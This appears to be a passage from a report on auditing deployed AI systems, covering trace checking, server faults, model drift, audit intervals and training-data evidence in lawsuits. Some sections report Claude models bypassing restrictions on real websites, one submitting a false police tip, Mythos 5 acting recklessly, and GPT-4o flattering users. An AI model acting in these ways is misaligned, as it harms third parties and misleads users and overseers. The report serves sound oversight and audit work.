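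Judges also have trouble with rules about the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, propose dividing the work. A language model labels individual events, and a conventional program checks their order against a rule written in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use for safety-critical systems. The insurer could write the rule that nobody may close a refused claim until a person has reviewed it as

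$$\Box\big(\text{refused} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{closed}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{reviewed})\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". When the assistant refuses a claim, the program notes that the claim must stay open until a review. It carries that condition forward through every later event, whether there are three of them or 3,000. If someone closes the claim too early, the program reports a breach and identifies the event that caused it. If nobody ever reviews or closes the claim, the rule is neither satisfied nor broken, so the insurer should also set a deadline.

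In experiments, this method detected breaches of such rules better than model judges did. Even when a small model did the labelling, the method matched or beat the most capable models acting as judges on their own. The judges were much less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules and kinds of event.

The program still depends on correct labels. If the labelling model does not label "I'm afraid we can't help with this one" as a refusal, the program will not apply the rule. The method is also best suited to checking procedures. It would show that nobody reviewed the holiday claim, but it would show that the refusal was wrong only if the insurer had also written a rule about the dates. It makes the account of what happened more reliable but does not explain why the model miscounted.

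### Faults in the servers

An investigator can also look for the reason in the wrong place. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that served the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the servers shared their work.
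- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
- New code released that week exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The model could then lose the most probable next token altogether.

If the insurer had been using one of the affected services, its trace could have shown the right clause, the usual model name and a bad answer. An auditor would have blamed the model when the fault was in the servers, for which the insurer had no records.

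Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply can still end in a correct answer. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of them, the average score falls by 0.4 percentage points, but a 1,000-question test with a score around 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

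Privacy protections slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad replies they needed to identify and reproduce the faults. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

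### Records that nobody had checked

In other cases the evidence exists, but nobody looks at it in time. Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents in July, the earliest of which dated from April. It started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The company acknowledged that both it and the firm that built the exercises could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

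Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but this makes it harder for outsiders to work out the causes.

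According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, apparently through a web page for tips about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The exact reason for the delay is not public. Anthropic could later reconstruct what the model had done, so it must have kept some record. The delay therefore more likely came from a failure to search the records promptly, or from slow reporting, than from a missing log. An automatic alert for any form sent to an outside website during a test could have caught the tip the same day, regardless of why the model sent it.

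### When the pattern is enough

Engineers can often fix a fault without knowing why the model erred. Anthropic withdrew the suspect code from Sonnet 4 even though it had been unable to reproduce the compiler fault on that model. The insurer could use ordinary code to count the days and block any refusal that contradicts the count. That would protect the next customer whether the model had miscounted or had reacted to the word "empty". Alamdari and colleagues also tested monitors that predict a breach and step in before it happens. The monitors significantly reduced breaches by AI agents while largely preserving the agents' performance.

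The customer's rights may not depend on why the model went wrong either. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. The insurer likewise owes its customer the cost of her kitchen.

An auditor can check a rate, such as a limit of 1% wrong answers, from the pattern of outputs alone. The same kind of evidence can also be enough to detect unequal treatment. If changing only the customer's name in several hundred replayed claims raises refusals from 3% to 9%, the auditor can report a breach without knowing how the model used the name.

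An auditor needs to know why a model did something when the remedy depends on the reason. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because of an honest mistake, closing the internet connection and writing clearer instructions would have fixed most of the problem. Anthropic later found that the model disregarded evidence and acted recklessly, which means that its training also needs to change. The reason also matters when a failure is so serious that nobody should wait for a pattern, or when a company claims that its fix works in situations it hasn't tested.

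Anthropic's progress since then gives some support to both sides. It never found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning in a separate test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement for a fault nobody fully understands, but it is harder to know how to remove the remaining 30% without knowing the cause.

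### Testing an explanation

Researchers could find out how much each kind of evidence adds by asking investigators to predict what the model will do in similar cases, since a correct explanation of an error should help them do so. For example, if the assistant miscounts days across the end of a month, it should also go wrong on a holiday from 20 September to 5 October, and do much better on one from 5 to 20 September.

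Several teams could investigate the same 50 wrong answers. Some would get only the traces, while others would also get the written reasoning, replays or the developer's internal tools. Each team would name a cause and predict the error rate for a set of altered conversations. The researchers would then run each conversation a hundred times, score the predictions against the results, and compare those scores with the score from simply predicting the assistant's usual error rate on each subject. If the teams with only traces predicted as well as the rest, auditors could stop asking for more. If no team predicted better than the usual error rates did, the explanations would be of little practical use, even if they sounded convincing.

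Some of the errors should come from faults the researchers planted, so that they know the true cause. Others should be wrong answers that the model gives only once in several hundred attempts, however the question is worded, to test whether investigators invent a cause for what is mostly chance.

The Mythos 5 incident would be a good real case to include, because Anthropic has published the transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Investigators could record their predictions of how the model will respond to particular edits before anyone runs them. Successful predictions would be better evidence than agreement between Anthropic and METR, since both could be misled by the same reasoning.

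## How quickly audit findings go out of date

Even a correct explanation of a fault applies only to the system that investigators examined, and that system may have changed by the time anyone reads their report. Suppose an auditor tested the claims assistant in March and found that 0.8% of its answers were wrong. By September the assistant may have the same name and chat window, but any of the following could be different.

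| What changes | Who knows | Does the insurer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | Usually, if the new version has a new name; less reliably if the developer updates a model under its old name |
| System prompt | The insurer's engineers | Yes, from its own change log |
| Safety filters | The developer, for filters on its servers | Perhaps only when customers meet new refusals |
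| Retrieved documents | The staff who edit policy documents | Only if they tell the team that runs the assistant |
| Tools | The insurer for its own; the developer for tools it hosts, such as web search | Often from release notes, sometimes after the change |
| Serving software and hardware | The developer or a cloud company | Rarely |
| Users | Nobody at first | Only by studying its own logs |

Developers make such changes to products already in use. In February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone, both in ChatGPT and for companies that rent the model, without changing its name. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 20 October 2026 list changes to web search that had taken effect on 6 and 14 October. In November the notes added three models, which had already been on sale for months, to the list of models whose text carries a hidden watermark. These changes may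 all be improvements, but audit figures from before the changes describe a slightly different product.

### A year of model releases

Anthropic's *Release notes* and its platform notes together record 12 launches of Claude models from December 2025 to November 2026, counting Fable and Mythos versions released together as one. That averages one launch a month, compared with one audit a year. Five of the 12 launches were new versions of Opus. An audit of Opus 4.6 at its launch in February would have described the newest Opus for ten weeks, and by late September four newer versions had been released.

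A customer doesn't have to switch to each new version. Anthropic keeps older versions available under their own names, and promises in *Model deprecations* to email affected customers before it retires one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was due to retire on 30 November 2026, with two months' notice. An insurer could therefore have kept an audited version for 14 months, which is long enough for a yearly audit to be useful.

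Moving to the next version may change the available settings as well as the weights. For example, code that sets a temperature for Claude Haiku 4.5 can produce an error with Haiku 5.5. If the insurer's auditor had tested the assistant at a temperature of 0.5, nobody could repeat the test on the new model with the same settings. A version can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, and restored it on 1 July. A company that relied on it would have needed a substitute the same day, even if nobody had audited one.

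### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

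The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good scores and launched the update.

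The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

The faulty model was in use for about five days. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on one randomly chosen day of the year would have had a 1.4% chance of testing it. Nobody outside OpenAI knew there was a reason to test that week, because the company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

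OpenAI reacted quickly partly because flattery is easy to notice. Less obvious faults can last longer, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's programming tool worse:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, told users why, and reversed the decision after 34 days.
- A bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It lasted 15 days.
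- A new instruction in the system prompt limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of tests, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

The three faults in the programming tool did not affect companies that rented the models directly, as the insurer does. An auditor who tested the models that way would have missed all three.

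### One model name, different behaviour

Several providers often offer the same open-weight model through endpoints, the addresses to which customers send their requests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. In the summer of 2024, replies from 11 of the endpoints differed statistically from those of the published weights. In trials, the test had typically caught about three-quarters of alterations such as compression or fine-tuning, so some of the other 20 endpoints may have differed too.

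The same closed model can also perform differently depending on which company sells access to it. Anthropic reported that the 2025 routing fault, which affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, never affected more than 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service. Routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some users could get repeated poor answers.

Unofficial resellers are much less reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting the source of that access. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The insurer can largely avoid this risk by buying from the developer or a documented partner.

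Each of these comparisons reflects a single point in time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for up to several months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

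If changes arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance that an endpoint gets through a time $t$ without one is

$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

At the average rate of 0.86 such changes a year, an endpoint has a 42% chance of going a year without one and an 81% chance of going three months. But the rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound on failures, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year, which would give an endpoint about a one in three chance of changing between yearly audits.

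Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The researchers asked four providers about some of the suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they could not share details, so most of the causes remain unknown.

A later method, which works without access to probabilities, uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it chooses. For instance, a model that used to answer a prompt with "yes" about half the time may start to answer "no" every time. Using this method, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. The annual rate would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint,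 but these were mostly cheap endpoints, and the period was too short for a precise rate.

Hardware can also cause detectable changes in a model's replies. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly compared samples of replies from the Kimi K2 model at several providers. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Kimi's own developer was completely stable, while at another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every new sample differed from the last. This may reflect constant variation between machines rather than repeated updates. When the comparisons showed a change at a third provider, Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed.

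A detected change does not mean that an audit finding has become false. New hardware might change the outcome of a few near-ties and leave the claims assistant's error rate at 0.8%. This distinction caused a dispute over the best-known early study of drift. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. Their first results showed GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers falling from 98% to 2%. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so the test had measured a change in its default answer, not a loss of ability. The study had also counted working code as a failure if the model put formatting marks around it.

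The critics were right about capability, but behaviour matters to auditors too. If the insurer's software is built to read bare code, added formatting marks may break it even though the model is as capable as before. Chauvin and colleagues note that the two versions in the 2023 study were openly different, so the newer studies are better evidence of changes that customers don't hear about.

### Remedies and their costs

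The simplest remedy is to test more often, as the AICPA and AIUC do with their quarterly tests of AI agents. A round of 2,000 questions would cost the insurer 26 pounds in model use and take about 33 hours to mark, at a minute per answer. Four rounds a year would take about 130 hours, which is manageable. However, a fault that began the day after a round could go undetected for three months.

Brundage and colleagues propose reviews triggered by events such as a new release, further training or a serious incident. This focuses reviews on the times when behaviour is most likely to change, but someone has to decide which events are serious enough to require one. For example, OpenAI thought its April update was minor, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

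They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is downgraded or flagged until an auditor has looked again. Information security and aviation already use similar rules. The insurer's finding might lapse when the developer changes the model version, when flood questions exceed 5% of the total, or after six months.

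It would be better for a finding to lapse only if a prompt change raises the error rate on an automated test by more than an agreed amount, rather than at every change. The insurer makes about 280 prompt changes a year, so a finding that lapsed at every change would last 31 hours on average, and retesting by hand each time would take over 9,000 hours a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate.

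Automated daily checks can narrow the gap between reviews. Suppose the insurer asks the assistant 200 questions a day from a large question bank and has software mark the answers. If 1% are normally wrong, it can expect two errors a day. An alert set at seven errors a day would give one or two false alarms a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the check would have an 87% chance of catching it on the first day. A rise to 2% would take about nine days to catch on average. The model use would cost about 950 pounds a year.

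Checking only whether the model has changed is even cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with near-tied prompts cost 52 cents per endpoint per year. These checks can't show whether a change matters, so they are most useful for deciding when to run the larger test. A provider could also recognise the checking prompts and treat them differently. A cryptographic proof of which model ran would be harder to evade, but it would not detect a change in customers' questions.

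Regulators can also approve changes before a company makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical software through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and how they could affect patients. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The insurer and its auditor could similarly agree that a new model version may go live if it gets at most 12 of 2,000 test questions wrong and does no worse than the old one on floods. Writing such a plan takes work upfront, and the plan won't catch problems that its tests miss. OpenAI's April update might well have met a plan that relied on the scores OpenAI was using.

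### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, and a new one after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

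The Act treats a tool that sets life insurance prices as high-risk. Switching such a tool to a new model version would not require a new assessment if its supplier had planned for that version and documented the limits and tests. An unplanned switch that broke the Act's accuracy requirements would require one, and so would using the tool to decide claims if the supplier had assessed it only for pricing.

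The definition gives companies a good reason to plan their changes. But a supplier can't tell whether an unplanned change has affected compliance without testing for it, so the rule works only alongside regular monitoring. The rule also covers only changes to the system itself. If a different group of people starts using the pricing tool and its errors double, the rule doesn't apply, and the supplier would have to catch the problem through its monitoring after release.

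### What a yearly review is good for

Some of what auditors examine changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews once or twice a year for governance, safety culture, security, incident response and the rules for approving a release. Illinois's annual audits will mostly cover areas like these. Interviewing staff every month would be expensive and would probably produce much the same answers.

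The sycophancy update is evidence both for and against this view. No yearly test would have caught the model, but the weakness in OpenAI's procedure existed before the launch. A reviewer who compared the company's rules for its models with its launch tests could have noticed that the rules discouraged sycophancy but no test measured it. The reviewer could also have asked what happened when expert testers disagreed with the scores. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and allowed doubts about behaviour to block a launch. A yearly review could check whether the company still follows the new procedure.

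Procedures can also change suddenly, for instance when a company dismisses its safety team or is bought by another company. Events like these should trigger an early review.

### Choosing an interval

Brundage and colleagues would match the interval to how fast each thing changes. For the insurer, that might mean the following.

| What the auditor reviews | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, staff responsibilities, access controls | Yearly, and after a serious incident or reorganisation |
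| The rented model | Before each new version goes live |
| System prompt, documents and tools | Automated tests at every change; an auditor samples them quarterly |
| Behaviour of the live assistant | Daily automated checks |
| The mix of customers' questions | Weekly, and after events such as a storm |

These intervals are guesses. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for monitoring among the field's open questions. A simple calculation shows what someone would need to know to answer it. Let $C$ be the cost of one review, $\lambda$ the number of harmful changes a year, and $h$ the yearly cost of leaving one in place. With a time $T$ between reviews, a harmful change lasts $T/2$ on average before a reviewer finds it, so the total yearly cost is roughly

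$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}.$$

Suppose a round of tests costs 1,000 pounds, two harmful changes occur each year, and each costs the insurer and its customers 500 pounds a day. The best interval between rounds is about 27 days. If a governance review costs 50,000 pounds and the harmful changes it covers occur once every two years, at the same daily cost, the best interval is about a year. The formula assumes that reviewers always find the fault, so more frequent reviews of lower quality could easily be worse.

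Nobody has good figures for $\lambda$. Studies of endpoints count detectable changes, most of which may be harmless, while companies' incident reports cover only the failures they found and chose to publish. Developers could supply better data by running the same tests before and after every change and recording the difference. For harmful changes, they could also record when each began and when someone noticed it.

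Auditors could measure how long their findings hold by repeating an audit's tests after one, three, six and twelve months, on the system then in use, and counting how many of the original findings are still true. With results from a few hundred systems, they could estimate how long each kind of finding lasts and use that to set its expiry date. They should include systems whose owners reported no changes, because those would show how often a finding expires without anyone knowing.

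## Whether a company can show acceptable data use

An audit finding about a model version's training data stays true permanently, while a finding about an assistant's error rate can become outdated within weeks. If a developer trained a model on pirated books, no later change to the system prompt or servers will undo that. The difficulty is establishing what data the developer used.

A company that says it used data acceptably is making four claims, and the evidence for each differs between a database and a language model.

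| Claim | Evidence for a database | Evidence for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful source: the company obtained the data lawfully | The form or contract through which each record arrived | Contracts for licensed data; for web pages, often only an address and a date |
| Permitted use: it used the data only for purposes it was allowed to | Logs of which programs and staff read each table | Records of which datasets went into each training run |
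| Customer inputs: it did not keep customers' messages, or train on them, beyond what it promised | Retention settings, and a search for rows older than the limit | The same for message logs, plus evidence that no training run used them |
| Deletion: deleted data no longer has any effect | A search of the database and its backups | A search of the stored datasets; for the weights, no accepted test |

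An auditor can pick one of an insurer's customers, find the form on which she gave her details, list the programs that read them, and search for her name after the insurer has deleted her file. Training a language model leaves no comparable record in its weights, so an auditor has to rely mainly on records the developer kept while building the model.

### Why "never" is hard to prove

An auditor can prove that a developer used a document by finding a match in one training set, but has to find and search every dataset and every training run to prove that the developer never used it.

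Random sampling is little help. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's conversations ended up among 10 billion training documents. An auditor who read three million documents at random would have a 26% chance of finding even one. A computer search for the text is much better, but it can miss a conversation that someone has shortened or stripped of names. It also covers only the datasets that the developer hands over.

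Even with a database, an insurer also needs a complete inventory of where copies might be to show that it doesn't hold a customer's file, since an employee may have exported the file to a spreadsheet. But the insurer can list most of those places, and searching each one gives a clear answer.

Showing that a company blocked access to data can be better evidence than searching for that data. If the program that assembles training data has never had permission to read customers' messages, the messages can't have reached the model through that program. The auditor would check the current permissions, every past change to them, and any exports by administrators. Cryptographic proofs of training data may eventually help too, but they are not yet practical for the largest models.

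### What an inside auditor can examine

Suppose the developer lets an auditor check how it handled data for the model that the insurer rents. The auditor could ask for six kinds of record:

- The source list names each dataset and where it came from.
- Licences show what the developer may do with the data it bought or downloaded, and for how long.
- Ingestion logs record when each batch of data arrived and how large it was.
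- Filters are the programs that remove unwanted text, such as personal details. The auditor can run them on test documents to see what gets through.
- Access controls show who and what could read each store of data.
- Retention settings show when the developer's systems delete customers' messages.

The auditor can also compare these records with one another. If the source list adds up to 14 trillion tokens but the training run used 14.3 trillion distinct tokens, a source is missing from the list. But this check finds only large omissions. A year of the insurer's conversations, at about 5,700 tokens each, comes to 3.4 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the total.

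For automatically collected web pages, a recorded address and date show where the text was, but no log can show whether the person who posted it had the right to. For instance, someone may have pasted a newspaper article into a forum without permission.

Reused datasets often come with unreliable licence information. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre et al., 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and over 50% contained errors. A developer could therefore be wrong about its rights to use a dataset even if it accurately recorded the licence it saw.

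Text generated by other models is even harder to trace. Suppose a model trained on customers' conversations writes practice dialogues, and a developer trains a second model on them. The second model's source list would include only "synthetic dialogues". To find the conversations, the auditor would also have to examine the first model's training data, and that model may belong to another company.

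### What developers have to publish

Most people will never see these internal records, so lawmakers have begun to require public summaries. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for these summaries and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". The template requires large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by amount of content. It requires less detail about licensed data.

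Compliance has been poor. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed the summaries available in early August. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so an outsider could not look up the pages. Some left out the name of their own crawler, which a website owner needs in order to block it. The wording was often evasive. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method of removing illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

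By early December the lab's page *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some of those models may be variants that another summary covers. The ten models graded B+ or better for both transparency and usefulness came from smaller or publicly funded developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 each got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

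The template also includes a question about whether the developer trained on users' prompts. A developer that trains on chats from consumers but not from business customers would have to answer yes, which doesn't help the insurer.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post "high-level" information about their training data. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published disclosures by the deadline, while xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures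 were broad and fell well short of describing particular datasets. Both companies said that their data may include copyrighted material, according to an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. An author cannot determine from that statement whether her book was included.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, models and use. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed some of the questions and added companies. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and shared nothing about the data behind their models, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that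 sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build models, including the data. This suggests that business customers can get answers when they insist on them.

None of these exercises checks whether a disclosure is true. A developer could get a high grade for a detailed list that leaves out its least defensible source.

### The records behind *Bartz v. Anthropic*

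Court cases give a better idea of what evidence works, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The court's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding not to train on them.

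The evidence came mostly from Anthropic's own files. According to the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), the company had obtained catalogues of the LibGen and PiLiMi books, with titles, ISBNs and hashes. It needed them partly to avoid duplicate books, which made its models memorise text and perform worse. Staff messages showed that the downloads were deliberate. When PiLiMi became available, a co-founder wrote "just in time!" and a colleague replied "zlibrary my beloved". Both sides matched the named authors' books to the downloaded files using hashes and similar methods, without having to extract any book from Claude.

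Anthropic was much less forthcoming about which books it had trained on. It produced a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Judge William Alsup ruled. He held such gaps against Anthropic because a company that relies on fair use has to prove it. An inside auditor should ask for the same kind of spreadsheet because it links stored data to a particular model.

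Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A company can therefore fail a requirement to obtain its data lawfully, even when a court accepts its use of the same books for training.

The quality of the records also determined who could claim. *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), from Authors Alliance, explains that the court left Books3 out of the class because it lacked metadata. The final list contained 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million copies, because many copies were duplicates and each book needed a catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration. Anthropic settled before trial for 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a work, so no jury weighed the evidence. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, reports claims for 91.3% of the works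 by April. The class gave up claims about past copying and training, but not about Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

### The inspections in the *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and OpenAI set up machines on which the newspaper's lawyers could search its training data. The lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching it by November 2024, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). In a related case brought by authors, the two sides agreed that the data would be inspected in a secure room at OpenAI's headquarters, on a computer without internet access, Futurism reports.

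The newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their search results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* disputes this, saying that a change the newspapers requested to one machine wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no actual data was lost. Whoever was right, an auditor should not keep the only copy of their results on the audited company's machine.

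The court also ordered access to what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May 2025 it told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", according to OpenAI's objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). OpenAI says the newspapers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. A magistrate judge later ordered it to provide 20 million, with personal details removed or masked. OpenAI appealed to the district judge and complied after the ruling.

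A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to measure quite rare events. If ChatGPT reproduced an article once in a million conversations, the sample would contain about 20 examples. If it contained none, the true rate would probably be below one in 6.7 million. That would be evidence about what ChatGPT shows its users, but it wouldn't rule out training on the article, because a model can be trained on an article without ever repeating it.

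*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are now asserting rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment on 2 November 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation has asked to file a brief that distinguishes training on pages, which it considers likely to be fair use, from fetching the same pages and reproducing them in answers, which it does not. An auditor checking permitted use would have to examine the two separately, because only retrieval leaves a trace for each request.

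### How the lawsuit changed a retention promise

The preservation order also affected people outside the dispute. OpenAI normally removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and doesn't train on them by default. OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order overrode the 30-day limit for consumer accounts and for most companies that rent its models.

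If the insurer had been one of them, a conversation from 20 April 2025 would have been due for deletion on 20 May, but OpenAI would have had to keep it until at least 26 September, when the obligation ended. The insurer would have broken any unconditional promise to its own customers to delete conversations on schedule, even if it had not changed its settings.

Companies with a Zero Data Retention agreement were not affected, because OpenAI never stored their conversations. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also exempt. An auditor can check a system that never stores messages more easily than one that is supposed to delete them, and a court can't order a company to preserve messages it never stored. But the developer then has no copy to use when investigating a complaint, so the insurer would have to rely on its own logs.

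An inside auditor could use a normal account to send marked test messages, then search the developer's logs for them 31 days later. The auditor should also search backups and any separate copies kept for security reviews. The insurer doesn't need anyone's permission to check its own account settings, including whether an employee has agreed to share conversations for training.

### When the model itself holds the data

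Deleting a log has less effect if the model can still repeat the text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained song lyrics in a form that could be reproduced, and that this memorisation was itself copying under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought the case. Simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, which were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence.

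According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covered only nine lyrics. The case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

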